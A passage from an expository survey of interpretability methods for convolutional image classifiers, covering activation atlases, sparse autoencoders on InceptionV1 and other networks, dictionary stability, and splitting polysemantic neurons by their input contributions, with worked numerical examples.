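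A dictionary for one class can also make an element look more monosemantic than it is. Suppose we factor only the cat positions in the worked example, A and B. One element, (1, 2, 0), describes both perfectly, and its heat map highlights only cats because there is nothing else to highlight. If we apply it to the car at position C, the best coefficient is 0.2, compared with 1 for the cat at position B. The element separates cats from cars much better than neuron 1, which responds equally to both, but it still responds to cars. To find such responses, researchers have to apply each element to images of other classes.

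## What do activation atlases show?

An activation atlas is a map of the activation vectors that a layer commonly produces across a dataset. It consists of many small synthetic images, with similar ones placed close together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with maps of InceptionV1 and used them to find unexpected associations, such as one between baseballs and great white sharks. An atlas gives an overview of what a layer's neurons do together, but it does not separate the features within an activation vector or show which neurons are polysemantic.

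### From a million images to one map

Carter and colleagues built their atlases as follows:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training images through the network. For each image, record the activation vector at one random position away from the edges. In mixed4c, each vector has 512 numbers.
2. Reduce every vector to two numbers with UMAP, an algorithm that finds each vector's nearest neighbours and places the points in a plane so that neighbours stay close together.
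3. Draw a grid over the plane. For each cell, average the original 512-number vectors of the points inside it.
4. Use feature visualization to make an image for each average.
5. Estimate which classes each cell supports, and label the cell with the top one.

In a 50×50 grid, each cell would contain 400 vectors on average. Some cells contain many more than others, and an atlas can show this by varying the size of each cell's image.

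For step 4, Carter and colleagues changed the usual objective. If v is the average for a cell and h is the activation vector of the image under construction, they maximize

(h · v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ

Suppose v is (1, 1). The vectors (10, 0) and (5, 5) both have a dot product of 10 with v, but their cosines are 0.71 and 1. With n = 4, the first scores 2.5 and the second scores 10. The cosine therefore favours images that activate the neurons in the same proportions as v over images that activate one neuron very strongly.

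In step 5, they estimate each activation vector's effect on the class scores with the gradient-based method described earlier for neuron groups, then average the results within each cell. The estimate is exact for mixed5b, the last module, because the class scores depend linearly on its activations, but it is approximate for earlier layers. In the earliest layers the values are small and the top class is fairly arbitrary, since a texture alone is weak evidence for any class.

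### Combinations that occur in photographs

A picture of a single neuron shows what activates that neuron, regardless of the rest of the layer, but neurons rarely act alone. Carter and colleagues compare them to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal less about English than the words they form. There are far too many combinations of neurons to inspect, about 10¹⁵⁴ even if each of the 512 neurons in mixed4c could only be on or off. Activation atlases sample activation vectors from photographs to select combinations that actually occur.

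In a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah considers the use of activations from real images to be the key insight of activation atlases. Most possible inputs look nothing like real images, and he sees little to gain from explaining how a network handles them. An atlas does not avoid such inputs entirely, because its images are still synthetic. The average of several real activation vectors may also be a vector that no photograph produces.

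In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) compared atlases with pictures of single neurons. They trained two convolutional networks on MNIST digits, one with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and one with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% accuracy. In the narrow network, the two kinds of picture were about equally easy to interpret. In the wide one, pictures of randomly chosen neurons were uninterpretable, but the atlas still showed digits and separated sevens with a crossing line from those without. On CIFAR-10, a wide network's atlas separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced, but a narrow network's atlas did not.

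A layer with 2,048 neurons should have plenty of room for ten digits, although the wide network also represented more details of each digit. A shortage of neurons is therefore unlikely to explain why neurons mix features here. However, Gilboa and Gur-Ari judged the pictures by eye, and a neuron with an uninterpretable picture is not necessarily polysemantic.

### Regions and layers of InceptionV1

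The top left of the mixed4c atlas contains animal heads. Below them are fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then ground without animals. Sand and rock gradually give way to beaches and open water. Other regions contain text, people, and fruit arranged mostly by colour.

Many of these regions do not correspond to an ImageNet class. For example, very few classes identify people, but people appear in many of the photographs. The cells that show people support classes for things people use, wear or do, such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". Among the cells that show water, "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" are mixed with "starfish" and "stingray", so the network does not seem to distinguish lakes from oceans at this layer.

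Features become more specific in later layers. In a companion post with the same title, Carter (2019) shows the areas that support "cabbage" in three layers. The images from mixed3b are very general, those from mixed4c resemble leaves but could belong to any plant, and those from mixed5b show leaves curled into balls. The overall layout changes too. In mixed4a there is a vague area for mammals, while in mixed4b animals and people are in separate areas, with some fruit and food between them.

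Carter and colleagues also report that new concepts appear as combinations of old ones. In mixed4c, sand and water are in separate cells, and both support "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single image shows the two together. This does not prove that the network has formed a sandbar feature. Receptive fields are larger in mixed5b, so one position can cover both sand and water. The atlas would then show them together even if the layer still represented them as separate features active at the same time.

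### Comparing two classes

An atlas can also be limited to the activation vectors that support one class. For "red fox", Carter found pointed ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, but also woods and snow. To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the images horizontally by how much more they support one class than the other. Three of these comparisons turned up something unexpected:

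| Classes | Unexpected image | Explanation that Carter and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel and scuba diver | A round, shiny metal object that strongly supports "steam locomotive" | The network uses locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks |
| Grey whale and great white shark | Something like a baseball | One detector responds to red stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth |
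| Frying pan and wok | Noodles, which strongly support "carbonara" | The training images contain more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles |

Researchers tested the network's associations by pasting small pictures onto photographs. When they added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

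A simple linear model can explain this sequence. Suppose the original photograph gives scores of 10 for grey whale, 8 for great white shark and 0 for baseball. The shark score starts high because both animals appear in water. If a small baseball adds 3 to the shark score and 8 to the baseball score, the scores become 10, 11 and 8, so great white shark has the highest score. If a baseball twice as large adds twice as much, the scores become 10, 14 and 16, and baseball is highest.

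To test how reliably this works, Carter and colleagues tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the class in question. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five images, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for each image. They also compared each patch with one of random noise to check that it did more than cover part of the original object. Two members of the team report in OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* that noodles fooled the network 45% of the time, and that some patches based on shared detectors succeeded up to 93% of the time.

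These experiments are the best evidence that the atlas shows things that influence the network's answers. People looked at the maps, predicted what would fool the classifier, and were often right. However, the success rates come from selected cases. Carter and colleagues note that many comparisons reveal no patch that fools the classifier, that they tested only one network, and that patches optimized by computer work much more reliably.

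The baseball and the noodles cause different kinds of mistake. The network treats noodles, a single feature, as evidence for a wok because the two often occur together. Carter and colleagues call the baseball detector a "multi-use" feature, one that responds to very different concepts that look alike. The detector may be polysemantic, or it may respond to only one visual pattern, red marks on a pale surface, which both stitching and a shark's mouth contain. The patches show that the network confuses the stitching with the mouth, but not whether it represents them as one feature or two.

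### Distances and averages

Distances between images in an atlas only roughly reflect how similar their activation vectors are. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from each other, but in 512 dimensions 513 points can. If a layer responds to ten kinds of object in equally different ways, any flat map has to place some of them too close together or too far apart. Carter and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into smooth paths across the atlas, such as one from a few fruits to many, because the activations may not change smoothly along the same path in the full space.

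Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, measured how well UMAP preserves neighbourhoods among activation vectors from one of InceptionV1's inception modules. The fit improved greatly between two and four dimensions and a little more up to eight, then levelled off. Each vector described a whole image, whereas those in an atlas describe single positions, so the numbers may differ for an atlas. Even so, two dimensions evidently lose some of the structure.

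Averaging also causes a problem when a cell contains different things. In the earlier three-neuron example, a cat has the activation vector (1, 2, 0) and a car has (1, 0, 2). If UMAP places equal numbers of cats and cars in one cell, their average is (1, 1, 1). A position that contains both a cat and a car has the vector (2, 2, 2), which points in the same direction. Feature visualization would therefore have the same target in both cases, and a reader could not tell whether the image came from positions containing both a cat and a car or from averaging separate cats and cars.

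Smaller cells reduce this risk but produce more images to look at. Carter and colleagues liken choosing the cell size to choosing the width of the bars in a histogram, and note that a bad choice can hide important features. The results also depend on UMAP's settings and on whether researchers use UMAP or t-SNE, a similar algorithm.

*TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) clusters activation vectors using all their dimensions, instead of averaging them by position in a flat map. It first sorts the vectors by length into overlapping ranges, then clusters the vectors in each range and draws a line between clusters that share vectors. The resulting graphs for InceptionV1 have branches, which separate activations for different image features. Graphs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR images have similar branches. The method needs its own settings, including the number of ranges and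 how close vectors must be to form a cluster. Carter and colleagues had also tried several clustering algorithms, but subjectively judged the images less interpretable than those from the grid.

### A map, not a dictionary

Each cell of an atlas represents an average of many complete activation vectors, while a dictionary element represents one component of such vectors. If a position shows a dog on grass, a dictionary can describe it as a dog element plus a grass element. An atlas places it in a single cell, which may be near other dogs or other lawns.

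This difference affects how much each method can cover. If any two of 100 features can be active together, there are 4,950 possible pairs. A dictionary can describe them all with 100 elements, while an atlas would need a cell for each pair, about twice as many as a 50×50 grid has. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that their method loses this compositional structure. They suspected that matrix factorization might recover some of it but did not know how. The number of distinct images in an atlas is therefore not an estimate of the number of features in the layer, and an atlas cannot show whether the layer has more features than neurons.

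Two atlases are also hard to compare, because the same feature can appear at the top of one layer's map and at the bottom of the next. Li and Scheidegger's tool reduces each layer to 15 dimensions and rotates one layer's points to match another's as closely as possible, so readers can follow the same photographs from layer to layer, or from one network to another.

### Do people agree on what the images show?

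Carter and colleagues described their atlas images themselves. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists to label atlas images independently, then measured the pathologists' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The network was a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks.

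For nine types of tissue, the pathologists' agreement was 0.58 on atlas images and 0.75 on real ones. On atlas images of cancers, agreement was 0.82 for broad groups in a small set of types, 0.37 for broad groups in a set of eleven types, and 0.11 for the eleven individual types. The pathologists also agreed less on real images when the categories were finer, so the low values partly reflect how similar the cancers look. Still, the results suggest that labels for broad regions of an atlas are more trustworthy than labels for fine distinctions.

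### Atlases compared with top-activating images

A page of top-activating images can reveal that a neuron is polysemantic. The page for 4e:55 shows both cats and cars. An atlas of mixed4e would probably place cat faces and car fronts in different regions, because most of the layer's other 831 neurons respond to them differently. Neuron 4e:55 contributes to the averages in both regions, but the atlas's images do not show this. The atlas would show that the layer as a whole distinguishes cats from cars, which a reader could not learn from the neuron's page.

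A neuron's top patches show its strongest activations, whereas an atlas samples positions at random and so mostly shows ordinary ones. But an atlas can miss rare features. If a feature occurs at one position in 100,000, a sample of a million vectors contains about ten examples, and averaging these with several hundred other vectors may hide the feature.

Some later tools keep individual neurons visible. *DORA* (2022) adapts the atlas to map a layer's neurons instead of its activation vectors. In its map of the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-18, neurons for related classes form clusters. In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2026) object that averages hide the individual images people need to see to find out why a network made a particular mistake. Their tool, which works with convolutional networks among others, plots each image as a separate point and shows a heat map of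 how strongly each neuron responds to it. A user who notices two overlapping classes can then look for the neurons that respond to both.

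## What do sparse autoencoders find in convolutional networks?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on convolutional networks find many elements that people can interpret, including curve detectors for orientations that no known curve neuron covers. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. However, most of the evidence is selected examples from InceptionV1, and two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn quite different dictionaries.

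### SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1. Researchers had already sorted many neurons in these layers into families, such as curve detectors, so Gorton could compare the dictionary elements with known neurons.

For each ImageNet training image, Gorton recorded the activation vectors at ten positions, or about 12.8 million vectors per layer. Training continued until an SAE had processed five billion vectors, so it went over the sample several hundred times. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many elements as the SAE had neurons to reconstruct:

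| Layer | Neurons covered | Expansion | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2× | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4× | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4× | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 8× | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 8× | 768 |

Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations. To avoid using most of the computation on them, Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the length of their activation vectors. This also seemed to reduce the number of dead elements. However, the dictionary probably describes weak activations less well than strong ones.

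Gorton interpreted each element using feature visualization and images from ten equal ranges of activation, from zero to the element's maximum. Using the full range helps because looking only at a single neuron's strongest responses can miss a second feature. Gorton also corrected a popular copy of InceptionV1 that normalized activations slightly differently from the original, which significantly changed the network's behaviour. Without the correction, the elements might not have been comparable with the neurons in earlier work.

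Element 196 of conv2d1 responds to brightness gradients, places where an image changes from light to dark. Researchers had been unable to classify neuron 44, which contributes most to this element and seems polysemantic. The SAE splits this neuron into elements for brightness gradients at various angles, for colour contrast and for striped or edge-like textures.

SAEs can also refine a neuron that already has a fairly clear meaning. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries between two regions, especially when one side is furry. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector and one for furry boundaries, both with the same orientation.

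### The missing curve detectors

Each curve detector in mixed3b prefers curves in one orientation. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues measured the detectors' responses to artificial images of curves at many orientations and radii. They expressed each response in standard deviations of the neuron's activation, which shows how unusual the response is.

A radial tuning plot shows the results on a circle, where the angle is the orientation of the curve and the distance from the centre is the strength of the response. A curve detector appears as a lobe pointing towards its preferred orientation. The plot covers the full 360 degrees because an arch turned upside down is a different curve, a bowl. If the lobes of the known neurons leave a gap, the family has no detector for that orientation.

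Gorton ran the same test on the SAE's elements. Some closely matched the known curve neurons, while others had lobes in several of the gaps. This is the paper's strongest result because the artificial curves vary only in orientation and radius, whereas in photographs an element might respond to something else that tends to appear alongside curves.

The new elements show that the layer's activations differ between these orientations, but not that the network has a separate feature for each one. Orientation is continuous, and an SAE may add an element between two existing ones because this lowers its sparsity penalty. Suppose that one neuron responds most strongly to curves at 0° and another to curves at 40°, and that a curve at 20° activates both at 0.6. If the SAE describes this curve with one element per neuron, an absolute-value penalty is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. With a third element that points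 equally towards both neurons, the penalty is only 0.85. If such curves are common, adding the third element lowers the average penalty, even if the network only ever uses the two neurons.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) mentions evidence that the curve elements form a continuous family. If so, the number of curve detectors an SAE finds may depend largely on its dictionary size, and a larger SAE might fill the remaining gaps in the family with more detectors.

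### The double curve neuron

Neuron 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. Earlier researchers had called it a double curve detector and suspected it was polysemantic. In Gorton's SAE, the three elements with the largest weights on this neuron are two single-curve detectors, one for each orientation, and another double curve detector.

The remaining double element could be a real feature, such as a shape that contains both curves, or the SAE may have failed to separate the two curves completely. To investigate, Gorton trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double element's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve elements rose.

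This pattern suggests that the double element is a failure of separation. A higher penalty alone tends to shrink every coefficient, so the rise in the single curve elements suggests that they took over activation from the double one. This could happen if, for example, a left curve activates neuron 359 and one other neuron, each at 1. An SAE can describe the curve using a single left curve element with a coefficient of 1.41, or using an element for each neuron, with coefficients that add up to 2. The difference matters little when the penalty is low, but a high penalty favors the single element more strongly.

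The comparison involves only three SAEs, whose dictionaries may differ partly by chance. It also doesn't show whether later layers treat the two curves as separate features. A next-layer neuron that takes input only from neuron 359 could not tell them apart, even if the SAE separates them.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents its results as examples. Gorton believes the examples reflect a general trend but does not try to show this systematically. Gorton therefore does not report what share of the elements are interpretable or how many polysemantic neurons an SAE can split.

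### Features that cross branches

Gorton's SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b each covered only one of the layer's four parallel branches. This saved computation, and Gorton expected the network to represent each feature in the branch with the smallest filters that could detect it. The known curve detectors seemed to support this expectation, since they are concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

The assumption was wrong for many features. Gorton later trained an SAE on all 480 neurons of mixed3b and measured the share of each element's positive weight that was in the 5×5 branch. That branch has 96 of the neurons, so an element with equal weights on all 480 would have 20% of its weight there. The most specialized element had about 80% there, some had almost none, and many were spread across branches. Nothing in the architecture keeps features in one branch, because the next module receives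 the concatenated outputs of all four.

Gorton argues that this does not invalidate the elements already found, but an SAE trained on a single branch will miss part of what the layer represents. If a feature uses neurons in two branches, the SAE can recover only the part of the feature's direction that lies in the branch it was trained on. The main result, about curve detectors, is probably the least affected, because they are among the elements most concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

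### Middle and late layers

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examined the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. The SAEs covered whole layers and had 16 times as many elements as neurons, or 8,192 elements for mixed4a and 13,312 for mixed4e. They used the TopK method with 32 active elements per position. Each SAE trained on about a billion activation vectors, taken from the ten positions with the largest activations in each image.

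Bozoukov found elements that were concentrated in particular branches and described them as follows:

| Layer and branch | Typical elements |
|---|---|
| mixed4a, 5×5 | Complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b, 5×5 | Animals in particular poses or positions |
| mixed4c, 5×5 | A mixture of poses and animals in general |
| mixed4d and mixed4e, 5×5 | Particular species, especially dog breeds |
| mixed4a and mixed4d, one 1×1 branch each | Colours |

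It makes sense for the 1×1 branch to detect colours, since recognizing a colour requires no information about neighbouring positions. Animals are common partly because ImageNet has many dog classes and because sampling only the strongest positions leaves out most backgrounds.

The evidence for specialization is weaker than the table suggests. Bozoukov reports that about 40% of the "total norm" of one mixed4c element is in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, but does not give the formula. If the 40% is a ratio of vector lengths, the element is hardly specialized, because equal weights on all 512 neurons would give √(64/512) = 35%. If it is a ratio of summed weights, equal weights would give only 12.5%, so 40% would be stronger evidence.

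Bozoukov also traced connections between layers. Elements for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to an element for animal faces in mixed4c, which leads to elements for white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. The first step resembles the mirrored pathways behind InceptionV1's dog-head neuron. To find these connections, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most closely related to an element, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and identified the element most similar to that vector. But removing an entire vector removes every feature at that position, so the change may have little to do with the original element. Bozoukov also describes the mixed4c element as detecting animal faces in one place and animals near the bottom of the image in another.

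To avoid dead elements, Bozoukov gave each element the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. This works less well when the best weights for detecting a feature differ from its direction, as they did for dogs in the two-neuron example. TopK can partly compensate by dropping weaker matches.

Gorton also explored mixed5b, the last module. According to Bozoukov, Gorton found interpretable elements within polysemantic neurons there, and a circuit connecting elements in mixed5a to elements in mixed5b. In a preliminary check, only a small fraction of mixed5b's elements were highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch. The pattern in mixed4e looked more like that in mixed3b.

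### A dictionary that ties rotated copies together

An ordinary SAE treats a curve and a rotated copy of it as unrelated, so researchers have to work out afterwards which elements belong together. Gorton's group crosscoder learns this relationship during training. Gorton made 32 versions of each image: 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, and a mirror image of each. The crosscoder receives mixed3b's activation vector at one position in the original image and is trained to predict the vectors at the corresponding position in all 32 versions.

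The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE, but each element now has a direction with 32 blocks, one for each version of the image. For example, suppose a layer has four curve neurons, each of which prefers a different orientation, and we use only quarter turns. The elements for two of the curves would be:

| Element | Original | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
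| Curve B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

If we move the first block in the first row to the end and shift the others one place to the left, we get the second row, so the two elements are the same feature in different orientations. To find such matches automatically, Gorton compared every pair of elements under all 32 transformations and kept each pair's highest cosine similarity.

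The blocks also show each feature's rotational symmetry. A curve element matches itself only after a full turn, whereas element 295, which detects lines, matches itself after half a turn.

When Gorton mapped the elements by similarity, they formed clusters that largely matched the neuron families researchers had previously identified by hand. One cluster contained divots and corners, arranged roughly from rounded to angular. The families were less distinct on a map of an ordinary SAE's elements, and Gorton says they are also fuzzy in mixed5b.

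However, the comparison with the ordinary SAE is not quite fair, because only the crosscoder's similarity measure ignores orientation. Detectors for curves at different angles would therefore be close together on the crosscoder's map but could be far apart on the ordinary SAE's map, even if both dictionaries detected curves equally well.

### Removing elements from an aircraft classifier

If a network uses what an element represents, changing that element should affect the network's output. Sharma (2026) tested this in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, using ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. Sharma trained the network to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, reaching 92.2% accuracy, and then trained an SAE with 8,192 elements on the 768 neurons of its last stage.

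Sharma inspected 100 elements with strong activations and selected eight that were easy to interpret. They responded mainly to things like landing gear, cabin windows, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight was completely monosemantic. For example, the element for the Boeing 737's rear landing gear also responded to the engines.

For each element, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most and intervened in two ways. The first was to blur part of the image, either the patch alone or the 3×3 block of patches around it. The second was to set the element to zero inside the network, either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions. The table gives the averages for the eight elements.

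| Intervention | Drop in the score for the correct class | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the element's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3×3 block around the element's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3×3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Silence the element at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Silence the element everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring shows that the network relies on the regions where these elements are active, but not that it relies on the elements themselves. A 3×3 block covers about a fifth of the image and may contain an entire engine or cockpit, along with everything else the network detects there. A random block is more likely to contain sky or plain fuselage, so blurring it would probably do less damage.

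Silencing a selected element is the more direct test, and it had very little effect. Silencing a random element had almost none, so the selected elements contribute something. Sharma concludes that the evidence for an aircraft's identity is spread over many elements and positions, and suggests silencing groups of related elements next.

The SAE itself may also explain part of the result. It reproduces 99.8% of the variance in the activations, but Sharma does not report how many elements are active at a time. The sparsity penalty does not depend on the lengths of the directions, so training could have lowered the penalty without making the code sparser. If hundreds of elements are active at each position, removing one would change little, even if the classifier relies heavily on landing gear.

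### When too many features are active

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that SAEs generally fail to recover a layer's true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, as in the earlier one, two features share a single number with opposite signs. If the first has strength 1.0 and the second 0.8, the shared activation is 0.2. The SAE assigns 0.2 to the first feature and 0 to the second. No method could do better from this activation alone, because the first feature at strength 0.2, with the second absent, would produce the same value.

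If only one feature is active at a time, this problem doesn't arise, and Cui and colleagues prove that the best SAE then recovers the features exactly. Their proof assumes that the encoder and decoder have the same weights and that features interfere with each other only negatively. It doesn't show how well SAEs work on a real image classifier, where nobody knows how many features are active at a position.

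One proposed method gives errors in some neurons more weight than errors in others, so that the SAE concentrates on neurons that are already fairly monosemantic. It was tested on a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using an SAE with 16,384 elements, 16 of them active at a time. Each element's score was the share of its top images that came from a single class, and the weighting raised this score.

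But the score measures agreement with class labels, so a monosemantic element for fur would do badly on it. Cui and colleagues also used this score to choose the weights for the neurons, which makes an improvement on it less surprising. Other scores might give a different result. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared established interpretability scores for SAEs on vision transformers and found that they did not correlate with one another.

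Another option is to build the sparse dictionary into the network. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) does this in a convolutional network for images of galaxies, because an SAE has only two layers and may be too simple to separate the features of an ordinary network. The network then has to base its predictions on a few active features. Sparsity doesn't guarantee that each feature has a single meaning, as Bricken and colleagues found when they trained language models with sparse activations.

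### Different runs, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAE* that different starts often lead to substantially different dictionaries. If a dictionary reflects the network's features, its elements should be much the same whatever the start. They trained SAEs several times on the same activations. For each pair of dictionaries, they matched the elements to be as similar as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the matches. This average, which they call stability, is 1 if both dictionaries contain the same directions.

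They give exact figures for DINOv2, a vision transformer, with dictionaries of 2,000 elements:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with an absolute-value penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the elements reappear in the second run and half are new. But an average cannot show this, because it would also be 0.5 if every element had a partner with a similarity of 0.5 and none really reappeared.

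Fel and colleagues address this by limiting where elements can be. In an archetypal SAE, each element must be a weighted average of actual activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. An ordinary SAE's elements can point anywhere, including in directions the network never produces. Averaging over millions of vectors would take too much computation, so they first group the activation vectors into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. The relaxed version, which lets each element deviate slightly from such an average, reconstructs the activations almost as well as a TopK SAE.

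Part of the gain in stability may come from the starting point. In the published code, each dictionary element starts at one of the cluster centres. If all runs use the same centres in the same order, they start with identical dictionaries, while ordinary SAEs start with different random ones. To measure the effect of the starting point separately, one could start an ordinary SAE from the same cluster centres in every run and see how much the learned dictionaries differ.

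A stable dictionary can also be wrong in every training run. In the earlier case where every position contained both a cat and a car, the only activation vectors were (3, 4, 2) and (3, 2, 4). Every weighted average of these two vectors mixes cat and car, so an archetypal SAE without the relaxation could never find the separate features.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries contain the right directions, including in convolutional networks. In one test, they made 2,000 images that each combined pictures of four objects, ran them through a network and trained an SAE with as many elements as there were kinds of object. They then looked for an element that was active whenever a given object was present. For a ResNet-50, the average accuracy over 12 sets of objects was 82% with a TopK SAE and 96% with an archetypal one.

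The 82% is weak evidence that ordinary SAEs work well. Each image showed four of the 9 to 20 kinds of object in its set, so if all kinds were equally common, an element that never activated would be right 56% to 80% of the time. Ordinary SAEs also had no advantage over two much older methods, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization and principal components analysis, which both scored 83%. The archetypal SAE did much better, but the test probably suits it, because with so few kinds of object, some cluster centres may already be close to the right directions.

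In the other test, they compared the elements with the weights the network uses to score each class. For ResNet-50, the best-matching element had an average similarity of 0.23 to 0.33 with a TopK SAE, depending on dictionary size, and about 0.6 with archetypal SAEs. For ConvNeXt, the relaxed version's result depended heavily on its settings. At the largest deviation allowed, it scored 0.12 with 512 elements, below the TopK SAE's 0.17, but 0.56 with 32,000. A high score means that a dictionary contains something like the network's class directions, but a dictionary of parts, such as fur, wheels and windows, could describe the layer well and still score low.

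Instability may matter less if it mostly affects unimportant elements. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares SAEs across several models, layers and dictionary sizes, and estimates how likely each element is to reappear in another training run. The elements that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the others add little. If this also holds for convolutional networks, researchers could train several SAEs and interpret only the elements that recur.

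Continuous features would need a different check. If curve detectors form a continuous family, one run might produce elements at 0°, 20° and 40°, and another at 10°, 30° and 50°. No element would recur exactly, although both dictionaries would describe the same curves. All three SAEs that Gorton trained to study neuron 359 contained recognizable versions of the two single curves, which is limited evidence that some curve elements recur.

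## Can a polysemantic neuron be split by what feeds it?

Researchers can split some polysemantic neurons into parts that each respond mainly to one feature. This works if each feature activates the neuron through different neurons in the layer below. The parts can add up exactly to the original neuron, so the network's output doesn't change, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only approximates a layer. But in the one convolutional network where researchers have compared the two methods, the SAEs' approximation lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and most SAEs did better than the split neurons on two of three measures of interpretability.

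### Different inputs for different features

Dreyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a neuron that responds to shaggy dogs and to mazes. Suppose this neuron takes input from three neurons in the layer below, which detect fur, parallel walls and strong contrast. Their weights are 2, 3 and 1. A photograph of a dog gives the lower neurons activations of (4, 0, 1), and a photograph of a maze gives (0, 3, 1). The neuron's outputs are:

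- Dog: 2·4 + 3·0 + 1·1 = 9
- Maze: 2·0 + 3·3 + 1·1 = 10

The outputs are almost the same, but the terms in the two sums differ. The lower neurons contribute (8, 0, 1) for the dog and (0, 9, 1) for the maze. These vectors are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.01, so an analyst can easily tell which feature caused the activation.

Splitting a polysemantic neuron by its inputs assumes that each unrelated feature reaches the neuron through its own set of lower neurons. This is plausible because dogs and mazes look different, and earlier layers detect the simpler patterns that distinguish them. But the assumption fails if the layer below has already mixed the two.

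### Clustering activations in the same layer

An earlier method, by O'Mahony and colleagues, uses the neuron's own layer instead of the one below. It clusters the neuron's top images by the layer's average activations, using k-means for the final assignment. Each cluster's average activation vector, scaled to length 1, becomes a new direction.

Averaging each cluster of images produces directions that are easier to interpret than the neuron, but it does not split the neuron itself. For example, the apple and sports directions from neuron 35 of Inception V3 do not add up to that neuron. The images in a cluster were also much more similar to the cluster's direction than to the neuron's, which is expected because the cluster's direction is the average of those images.

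A small test with people is better evidence. Eight participants, three of them experts, saw images that scored highest on directions from the layer's first eight neurons. In four questions, they had to pick the image that did not belong with four others, and they all answered every question correctly. In other questions, they agreed with a proposed label 97% of the time. The directions therefore seem to have clear themes, at least for the images that match them best.

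The clusters can also reflect things in the images that have nothing to do with the neuron. Suppose the dog and maze neuron has a neighbour that detects grass:

| Image | Dog and maze neuron | Grass neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 9 | 12 |
| Dog on a sofa | 9 | 0 |
| Maze with a lawn | 10 | 12 |

The dog on the lawn is a distance of 12 from the other dog, but only 1 from the maze, so clustering would group the images by grass. If the grass has no effect on the dog-and-maze neuron, both dogs have the same contribution vector, (8, 0, 1), so clustering the contributions would put them together.

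### Clustering the contributions

PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, does exactly this. For a neuron with activation a, it calculates the contribution of each lower neuron i as

rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂a/∂aᵢ

The derivative is how much the neuron's activation would change if the lower neuron's activation changed slightly. In the example, it equals the weight, so the dog's first contribution is 4 · 2 = 8. PURE calculates a contribution vector for each of the neuron's top 100 images and clusters the vectors with k-means. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" neuron. For a new image, PURE calculates the contribution vector and assigns it to the cluster with the nearest centre.

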